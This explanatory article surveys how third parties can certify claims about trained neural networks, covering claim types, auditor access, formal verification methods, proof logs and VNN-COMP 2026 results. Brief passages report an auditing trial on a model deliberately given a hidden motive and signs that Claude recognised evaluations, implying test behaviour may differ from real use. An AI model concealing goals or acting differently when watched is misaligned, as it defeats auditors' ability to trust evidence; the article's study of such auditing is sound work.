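# Which claims about a trained neural network can a third party certify

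## What a certificate claims and what evidence it rests on

To certify a neural network, an outside party examines the trained model and vouches in writing that it meets a stated requirement. ISO, the international standards body, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The practice comes from older industries, and aviation is the usual model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per working hour. Engineers must also document the software's development from requirement to finished code. Much less of a neural network can be traced this way because nobody wrote the rules it follows, so an assessor first has to work out what anyone could claim about it and on what evidence.

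### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last list is the output. A single unit might compute max(0, 2a − 3b + 1) from two inputs a and b, which is easy to understand. Large models have billions of weights, which a training program sets by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error in the outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

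A language model is a network that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies.

A trained network's weights determine its outputs, so a computer with the weights and an input can calculate the output. It is harder to tell from the weights what the outputs will be across all inputs. Which units drop to zero depends on the input, so a weight that has no effect on one text may be decisive on the next. The straightforward way to learn what the network does with a text is to run it on that text, but nobody can run it on every text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different texts of only 20 tokens.

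Researchers have tried to read networks from the inside, with mixed results. A network's intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, are opaque to a human reader. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained one copy of a model to turn activations into English and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the English. They describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial in which auditors examined a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. The auditors found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. The tool's explanations can be wrong, and sometimes describe text that was never in the conversation. Méloux,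 Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Google DeepMind's team announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company Goodfire, however, holds that individual units are more readable than people assumed, partly because removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Even if Goodfire is right, labels for what each unit does on familiar text would not be enough to predict what the whole network does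 on unfamiliar text.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a clinic lets patients write to a language model that can consult the clinic's records, and the clinic wants the model never to reveal a patient's name. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists data leakage among the privacy risks of clinical AI. A certificate for this model needs to identify the model, the specification, the inputs the claim covers, the evidence and the date.

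A product name does not identify a model. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) lists everything that affects a network's execution, including its architecture, routing, numerical precision and quantization (storing weights with fewer digits). For the clinic's system, an assessor would add the instructions that precede each conversation, the rule for sampling tokens and any filter on the replies. Tying the certificate to one exact set of weights is a separate problem, for which there are cryptographic tools.

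The specification is the property to certify. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard that fixes the field's vocabulary, a requirement may be any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. Mathematical and statistical methods, however, need a property precise enough that a computer can check whether an output violates it. A computer can check that an output "contains no full name from the clinic's register", but not that it "reveals no patient's name". The checkable version misses initials, misspellings, a name written backwards and descriptions such as "the headmaster of the village school", and it raises a false alarm when a doctor shares a patient's name. The workshop's participants noted that formal verification often cannot handle properties of meaning, because these typically have no analytical form. Simpler-sounding properties are also hard to specify.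 Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that the field still lacks an agreed measure of when a model counts as "robust".

The claim must also specify which inputs it covers. The assessor can name a set of inputs or an operating distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs arrive in use. Levy and Perl cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes of syntax, so a claim that holds for neatly punctuated questions may fail for questions as patients type them. They propose that a public authority set both the input domain and the acceptable failure probability before engineers measure anything, because choosing an acceptable risk is a value judgement.

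The evidence may be a proof, a record of sampled outputs, or findings from inside the network, and a reader needs to know how the assessor obtained it. Sometimes the reader cannot see the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

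A certificate needs a date because models and their surroundings change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. For the clinic, connecting the model to a second database would break such an assumption.

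### Why a third party

The developer and the clinic could run the same tests, but their interests in the result differ. ISO/IEC counts the provider of a product as the first party, including any outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control. The second party is anyone with a user's interest, including regulators who protect consumers. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, only a third party certifies, and a developer who vouches for its own model issues a "declaration".

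Independence adds little to a complete mathematical proof, because anyone can recheck it. It matters wherever the evidence depends on judgement, as in testing, where someone picks the prompts, decides what counts as a failure and chooses when to stop. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of a check, or to sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

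Brundage and colleagues observe that company statements may draw on deep insider access but lack credibility, while third parties without a conflict of interest often have too little access to assess the risk. Some companies are trying to give independent evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise and hold no equity in the firm they examine, and announces that it has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

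### One wish, three claims

A claim about a model's behaviour can take three forms:

- *Universal claim:* for every input in X, the output satisfies S.
- *Rate claim:* on inputs drawn from D, the failure rate is at most p, with confidence c.
- *Dispositional claim:* the model is disposed to do S everywhere.

Here S is the specification, X is an input set and D is an operating distribution. The clinic's wish can be stated in all three forms, but each form is a different promise.

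For a universal claim, let X be the 10,000 questions formed by asking "Who had the appointment at this time on this date?" about each appointment of the past year, and let S be the absence of any full name from the register in the reply. If the program always takes the most probable token, it always gives the same reply to the same question, so an assessor can check the claim by asking all 10,000. If X is every possible message of 200 tokens, it has 10^1000 members, too many to test one by one, and the assessor has to reason about them together. When a language model draws tokens at random from the full list of probabilities, every token has some chance of appearing, and so does every name, which makes the claim that a name never appears false. The assessor must then either fix the rule for drawing tokens or weaken S, for instance to "the chance of a name is below one in a billion".

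For a rate claim, let D be the stream of messages that the clinic's patients send in ordinary use, with p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 95%. In symbols, with x a message and y the model's reply, the claim is

Pr(y violates S, when x comes from D) ≤ p.

A clinic with a million messages a year could see about 100 leaks, and the certificate would still be true. The 95% describes the assessor's procedure, which over many repetitions yields a false bound at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular model is safe. The claim also does not cover a journalist or a blackmailer who words messages to extract names, because such messages are rare or absent in D. Levy and Perl accept the same limit for their own method, which measures ordinary reliability and not resistance to deliberate attacks.

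The dispositional claim, "This model keeps patients' names to itself", has no X and no D. It is meant to cover the blackmailer, the message in a language no tester tried, and next year's database. Of the three claims, it is the closest to what the clinic wanted, but also the vaguest. People call a colleague discreet even after one slip, so the assessor would have to say how many slips are compatible with the disposition.

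The three claims have a common origin, but they don't all imply one another. A universal claim over X implies a failure rate of zero for any distribution whose inputs all lie in X. A low failure rate doesn't imply the universal claim, because the rate can be below 1 in 10,000 even if one message extracts a name every time. A claim about a disposition implies the universal claim for every X if it allows no exceptions. If it describes only a tendency, it implies neither of the other claims until someone quantifies that tendency.

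### What each claim asks of the assessor

To certify a universal claim over a large set, the assessor needs a method that covers inputs nobody has run. Such a method is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that refuses every certificate is sound. Many practical methods give up some completeness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes abstract interpretation as trading completeness for speed. Abstract interpretation calculates a range wide enough to contain every output the network could give on X. If the whole range is acceptable, the claim is proved. If part of it is not, the method returns no verdict, because the network may give an unacceptable output or the range may simply be too wide.

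Even if a certification method is sound on paper, the software that implements it must also be sound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier programs for certifying outputs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit.

A rate claim is instead certified with a small, stated chance of error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate similarly, as a rule that asserts a claim with error probability at most α, whatever is true of the network. A confidence of 95% corresponds to an α of 5%. The assessor needs inputs drawn from D, which for the clinic means real patients' messages or a convincing substitute. The assessor also needs a *grader*, which is the program, model or person that marks each output as a failure or not. The grader's mistakes affect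 the measured rate. If a program that searches for registered names misses one leak in five and raises no false alarms, 8 observed failures per 100,000 replies means about 10 actual failures.

Both claims depend on the access the developer gives the assessor. With *black-box access*, the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* includes the weights and activations and, as defined in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), permission to train the model further. The assessor can then use the network's gradients (how its output shifts with small changes of input) to search for failures, and can retrain the network to bring out dormant abilities. The same paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box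 access as the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. Black-box access can be enough for a rate claim, which concerns only outputs, but a proof about a network's calculations generally requires access to the weights.

Black-box testing cannot answer some questions about how a network reaches its outputs. In one study, He and colleagues compared a small network containing loops with a loop-free chain that had the same input–output behaviour at the time the output was read. The two differ in how tightly their parts are integrated, but no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. When the researchers recorded a single interior unit, they could tell the networks apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

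Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same behavioural dispositions, whatever happens inside them. But an assessor never sees every input, and so needs some reason to think that whatever produced good behaviour under test will also operate on untested inputs. Tests provide that reason only if the model treats them like ordinary use, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Using a tool for translating activations, Anthropic found signs that Claude thought it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

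## Proving a property for every input in a set

A network with two input variables is enough to show how an assessor can prove a claim about every input in a set that is too large to test one by one.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take the network

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Here ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit. The input set X contains every pair (x1, x2) in which both numbers lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The specification is that y is at most 0.3. X has infinitely many members, so testing them one at a time can't prove that all of them meet the specification.

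The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The difference x1 − x2 ranges from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x2 − x1. After the ReLU, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2, so y lies between 0 and 0.4. This range includes every value y can take, but it extends above 0.3, so the calculation neither proves nor disproves the claim.

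The range is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores the link between the two units. When x1 − x2 is 0.2, x2 − x1 is −0.2, so the second unit is zero. Splitting the problem into two cases restores the link. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 0.2. If x1 is less than x2, the first unit is zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 0.2. Every input falls under one of these cases, which proves the claim.

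Now suppose the specification were "y is at most 0.15". The input (0.6, 0.4) gives y = 0.2, so the claim is false. Such an input is called a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

### Tighter bounds

Interval bound propagation does the same calculation for a large network, passing a range for every unit from layer to layer. It takes little compute, but each layer discards more information about how the units' values depend on one another. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 claims about networks that recognise handwritten digits. It proved none of them, while linear bounds proved six.

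A linear bound limits each unit by a straight-line formula in the inputs rather than a single number. If a unit's input is positive throughout X, or negative throughout, the ReLU is a straight line there, so the formula is exact. Undecided units, whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, need separate upper and lower bounds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual ones. The upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower bound is αz, where the verifier may choose any α between 0 and 1.

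In the small network, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. If d is x1 − x2, the first unit is at most 0.5d + 0.1 and the second is at most −0.5d + 0.1. When the verifier adds the two bounds, d cancels and y is at most 0.2. Linear bounds therefore prove the claim without splitting.

Zonotopes track the same links by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.1e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1e2. Weighted sums are exact, but each undecided ReLU adds a new unknown to cover the error of replacing a bent line with a straight one. With the formula used in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026), the two units become 0.5d + 0.05 + 0.05e3 and −0.5d + 0.05 + 0.05e4. Their sum is 0.1 + 0.05e3 + 0.05e4, which lies between 0 and 0.2, the exact range of y.

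The bounds are sometimes looser than this. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) work through a similar network, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs between 0 and 1, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. The network's true maximum is 2. Their zonotope allows values up to 3, and the tighter formula from Debbas and colleagues allows values up to 2.5. Neither bound is tight enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2.2.

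### Branch and bound

When bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem, as in the hand proof. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier either cuts the input set into smaller pieces or takes a unit that could be active or zero and treats the two phases as separate cases. It then computes bounds for each part. The claim is proved if every part passes and false if any part yields a counterexample. If a part remains undecided, the verifier splits it again.

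Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 proves that the output of the network from Athavale and colleagues never exceeds 2, because the output is 2x1 in one case and x1 + x2 in the other, and neither can exceed 2. For the original network, splitting the inputs once, at x1 = 0.5, lets plain interval arithmetic prove the claim it had failed to prove. Where x1 is at most 0.5, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.1, so the units are at most 0.1 and 0.2, and y is at most 0.3. By symmetry, the same bound on y holds in the other half.

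With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations of phases, so the choice of what to split matters a great deal. A split may also do little good by itself, because standard linear bounds treat each unit separately, and fixing the phase of one unit need not tighten the bounds on the others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a verifier, α,β-CROWN, that addresses this by including the condition from each split in the bound calculation. It runs the calculations on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once.

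### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

An older approach treats verification as a search for an input that breaks the claim. Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early tool, Reluplex, in 2017. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm. Simplex is the classic method for linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist.

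For the small network, call the outputs of the two units b and c. The solver receives the equation y = b + c, the limits on the inputs, the limits 0 to 0.2 on b and c, and the negation of the claim, y ≥ 0.3. At first it ignores the ReLU rules, so it might return x1 = x2 = 0.5 with b = c = 0.15. These values satisfy the constraints, but the real network would give b = c = 0 on these inputs, because ReLU(0) = 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases for one of the units. When x1 ≥ x2, the ReLU rules become the linear equations b = x1 − x2 and c = 0, and no solution has y above 0.2. The other case gives the same limit, so the solver reports "unsat" (unsatisfiable). *LLM2Cert* (2026) explains that this result means no counterexample exists.

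Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, which became a standard test for verifiers. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) checked four specifications on each network, 180 claims in all, with a limit of five hours per claim. Their most successful version of Marabou, a verifier that, like Reluplex, combines linear programming with case splits, proved 107 claims and found counterexamples to 44. The other 29 were undecided at the time limit, although each network has only 300 hidden units.

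### Properties that a verifier can check

Many properties can be put to a verifier because a ReLU network with known weights is equivalent to a formula of linear arithmetic. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that the formula grows only in proportion to the network. The weights must be fixed numbers, since a formula with unknown weights would multiply unknowns together and no longer be linear. The properties that researchers most often verify are these:

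- *Output range:* for every x in X, the output stays between two stated limits.
- *Local robustness:* every input within a distance ε of one given input gets the same answer as that input.
- *Global robustness:* any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer, at least where the network is confident.
- *Monotonicity:* raising an input never lowers the output.
- *Equivalence:* for every x in X, the outputs of two networks differ by at most δ.
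- *Stability:* from every starting state in a region, a controller brings the system it steers to a chosen target and keeps it there.

Wurm adds non-interference, which requires that changing a private part of the input never changes the output.

Local robustness is a claim about inputs close to one particular input, so an assessor has to prove it separately for each input of interest, including any added later. George and colleagues did so for a simple classifier of digits drawn on an 8-by-8 grid. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and they proved it robust around 318.

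Global robustness would cover that image too, but it can't require every pair of nearby inputs to get the same answer. A classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore require nearby inputs to get the same answer only when the network is confident about both. They argue that this is still useful where people review the low-confidence answers.

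An equivalence proof lets an assessor extend a result from one network to another. Debbas and colleagues bound the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized (lower-precision) copy. If the original's output never exceeds 0.2 and the copy's output never differs from it by more than 0.05, the copy's output never exceeds 0.25, so a claim of "at most 0.3" holds for both.

Stability involves a sequence of actions, so proving it usually requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the verifier shows that this quantity falls from every state in a suitable region except the target, then by a theorem the system will settle at the target. A barrier certificate similarly proves safety. It is a function with low values on the starting states and high values on the unsafe ones, and the verifier shows that the system can never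 move from low values to high ones. Both proofs rely on equations for the system under control. If those equations are wrong, the proofs don't establish that the real system is stable or safe.

### Guarantees built into the architecture

Some properties follow from the way a network is built, whatever values training gives its weights. If no weight is negative and the activation rule never decreases, the network is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this layer by layer. If a layer's inputs rise or stay the same, so does every weighted sum, because no weight is negative. The activation rule preserves this order, so the same argument applies to the next layer. In the paper's network, each weight is the square of an unrestricted number that training adjusts, so no weight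 can become negative.

An assessor can check such a guarantee by confirming that the network has the stated form, which is far easier than a search. Monotonicity also reduces the computation needed for other proofs. On a box of inputs, a monotone network gives its highest output when every input is at its maximum and its lowest when every input is at its minimum, so running the network on those two points gives the exact output range.

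Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to learn barrier certificates for large systems. They divide the possible states into boxes and check a finite number of conditions at the boundaries, using a simulator in place of equations. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their proof also needs the system itself to be monotone, which the architecture does not guarantee, although it does guarantee that the certificate is. In a monotone traffic network, for example, having more cars on a road now never leads to fewer later.

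Another kind of layer caps how fast the output can change. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds networks from such layers so that the output never changes by more than γ times the change in the input. If γ is 2 and the output is 0.5 below its limit, no input change smaller than 0.25 can push the output over the limit. The assessor needs only one run of the network and one multiplication to check this.

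These designs restrict what a network can learn. The small network above is not monotone, since raising x1 from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers y when x2 is 0.5. No network with only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations can therefore compute the same function. The restriction may be acceptable for tasks that fit it. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have used monotone lattice networks, which interpolate between stored values, in working ranking systems. The alternative is to train a network without this restriction and verify monotonicity afterwards, but verification may find a counterexample.

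### Proof logs that others can check

Anyone who can run the network can check a counterexample, but a claim that no counterexample exists is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. It is more practical to have the verifier output a proof of its result and to check that proof with a much simpler program.

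*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced proof logs for neural networks. Each log is a tree in which the branching points record case splits and the end points record why each case is impossible. The reason is given as a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, and the sum contradicts the limits on the variables. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear constraints of this kind have no solution.

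For the small network, the tree has one split and two end points. In the case where x1 is at least x2, the equations are y = b + c, b = x1 − x2 and c = 0. Adding them with multipliers of 1 gives y = x1 − x2, so y is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This contradicts the negated claim, which requires y to be at least 0.3. The other end point is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. A checker has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the two cases cover every input. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

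In the 2022 tests on ACAS Xu, writing the log added 5.7% to the running time on average. But logs can be very long. The average ACAS Xu proof had about 302,000 entries, which Isac, Refaeli and colleagues cut to about 53,000 by removing unnecessary ones. This reduced the average time to check a proof from 66 seconds to about 8, while the original verifier took 266 seconds to answer a question. On a larger digit classifier, with seven layers of 250 units, checking took longer than solving until they pruned the proofs.

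The checker also has to be trustworthy. Desmartin and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic and proved its central part correct in the theorem prover Imandra, though it runs more slowly. George and colleagues use the proof language Lean to recompute the bounds that outside tools supply. For their 30 claims about digits, an outside tool reported 13 proofs, while Lean had checked six. They don't count the tool's results as established until Lean has replayed them, and even that replay uses ordinary rounded arithmetic.

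A developer can run the compute-intensive search on its own computers and hand over the result with a log. The assessor still needs the weights, because they appear in the equations, but doesn't have to trust the developer's verifier.

### A drug-dosing controller from start to finish

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) combine several of these pieces in *Vancomycert*, a case study of a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too little fails to treat the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The network takes five inputs (the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and outputs a dose every 12 hours. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. The output unit is also a ReLU, so the network cannot output a negative dose.

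The team wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, L, however long treatment lasts. Marabou can't prove this directly, because it handles linear constraints on a single run of the network, whereas the drug's course in the body involves exponentials and an unlimited number of doses. In the standard model they used, a dose D produces the concentration

C(D, t) = D · ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

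after time t. Here ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads.

They therefore looked for a simpler property of the network that would imply the full claim. For a given patient, the curve always peaks at the same time after a dose, at a height proportional to the dose. Call that height K·D. It is then enough that, for every concentration c between 0 and L, the network's dose f(c) satisfies

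c + K·f(c) ≤ L.

If the limit is 40 units and the blood already contains 30, the next dose may add at most 10 at its peak. This condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it over the whole permitted range of temperatures, cell counts, ages and weights.

The team used the proof assistant Rocq to extend the result from one dose to all doses by induction. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit L until the next dose is due. If doses are at least as far apart as the time to peak, the contribution of every earlier dose has peaked and is falling. The new dose adds at most K·f(c), so the total stays within L until the following dose, when the argument repeats. The team stated the network's property once in the specification language Vehicle, which translated it for both Marabou and Rocq so that the two halves of the proof would match.

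Marabou couldn't handle strict inequalities, which arise when a verifier negates "at most", so the team replaced the property with two slightly stronger ones and proved in Rocq that these were sufficient. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, for example, the dose must fall below a tiny threshold that counts as zero.

The proof is weakest where it relies on Marabou's result. Rocq checks the induction but accepts that result as an axiom, without a proof log, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to add checkable certificates.

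The theorem also does not show that the network treats the infection effectively. A network that prescribed almost nothing would satisfy the safety property and leave the infection untreated. The training data came from simulated patients, and the team did not evaluate how well the network treats them.

The published formulas have another gap, because their running total includes only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is missing from the total used for later ones. The induction could probably be extended to include this drug, since the initial amount only declines, but the theorem as written does not cover it.

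## How far proof reaches: network size, type of question and computer arithmetic

The vancomycin controller has 192 hidden units, while large language models have billions of weights. The best public record of what verifiers can prove about networks between these sizes is VNN-COMP, a competition that has run every year since 2020. It grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams with thirteen tools in 2026.

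### The 2026 competition

Each question in the competition consists of a trained network, a property and a time limit. Research groups and companies propose the questions, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guesses therefore has to be right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points.

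The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives these results:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Wrong, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
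| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions. Vibecheck settled 92%, although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting, still settled 46%. Some of the lower totals partly reflect how many questions a team chose to enter. Bright, for example, handles only certain kinds of ReLU network and entered 11 groups of questions.

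The 94% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of settling a question about some other network. The proposers chose questions that were neither trivial nor hopeless, and several simplified their networks so that the tools could process them. Some also removed every question that a basic method could answer, which makes the competition harder than a random selection of questions would be.

The last column is also easy to misread, because it includes claims of a violation made without a valid counterexample and omits false proofs that nobody refuted. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer mention multiple reports of bugs that led verifiers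 to make false claims of safety, and point out that verifiers run to more than 20,000 lines of code.

Two sets of questions test for false proofs directly. One consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the proposer knew in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, includes properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. The organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof with every "proved" verdict. Until then, an assessor who relies on a verifier that produces no proof log should at least run a second, independently written verifier.

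### Large networks with easy questions

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable constants, mostly weights). The competition included 18 questions about it, covering changes that ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. When only one pixel can vary, far fewer units can switch between zero and active than when every pixel can. Another group of networks had up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs.

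The α,β-CROWN team proposed another set of questions about two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, at least 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU. The team therefore limited the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

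Even when two networks compute the same function, a property can be harder to prove for one than for the other. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are undecided, which makes the property harder to prove.

Computer memory sets a more practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for computing bounds must keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. They adapted two techniques for training large models across many processors. This makes room for larger networks but does not tighten the bounds, because the calculation is the same.

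### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, in which the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to keep those bounds on the correct side of the decision. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained this way. Each has a standard accuracy, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and a certified accuracy, which is the share it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness.

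The proofs cover every image within a stated radius of the original. A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A radius of 2/255 allows each number to rise or fall by up to 2, which is less than 1% of the range and practically invisible. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of about 3%, which a viewer might notice as faint grain. Kaulen used these two radii for the four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For the other two classifiers, which sort the 200 kinds of object in TinyImageNet, the radius was 1/255. A CIFAR-10 photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers, so a single proof with a radius of 2/255 can cover about 10^2147 different images, all of which look like the same photograph. The proof does not cover that photograph shifted sideways by one pixel or taken in dimmer light, or another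 picture of the same object.

At a radius of 2/255, the basic network had a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The network trained for 8/255 scored 57.19% and 35.49% on the same measures. It gets more than four in ten ordinary images wrong and is certified correct on only about one in three, for changes that people would hardly see.

α,β-CROWN also had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks were unfinished when it ran out. Timeouts can make networks hard to compare. A wider version of the 2/255 network had a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, with 1,433 timeouts among its 10,000 images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, depending on how many of the unfinished images are robust. The basic network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so these tests do not show which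 network is more robust.

### Why some questions are harder than others

Even for a single network, some questions take far more computation to answer than others. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the worst-case computation grows as the problem gets larger. Wurm applied it to questions an assessor might ask about a trained ReLU network.

*Claims about every input.* A claim that every input in X meets a specification belongs to the complexity class co-NP. A single counterexample disproves such a claim and is short and quick to check, but a true claim may have no comparably short proof.

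These claims are also co-NP-complete, meaning they are at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP. Wurm shows this by turning logical formulas into networks. For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a) and (not b)" sets three conditions. When each input is 0 for false or 1 for true, the matching network outputs the number of conditions met. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of 0s and 1s. No choice of a and b meets all three conditions, so the output never exceeds 2. A verifier that proves this about the network also proves that the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

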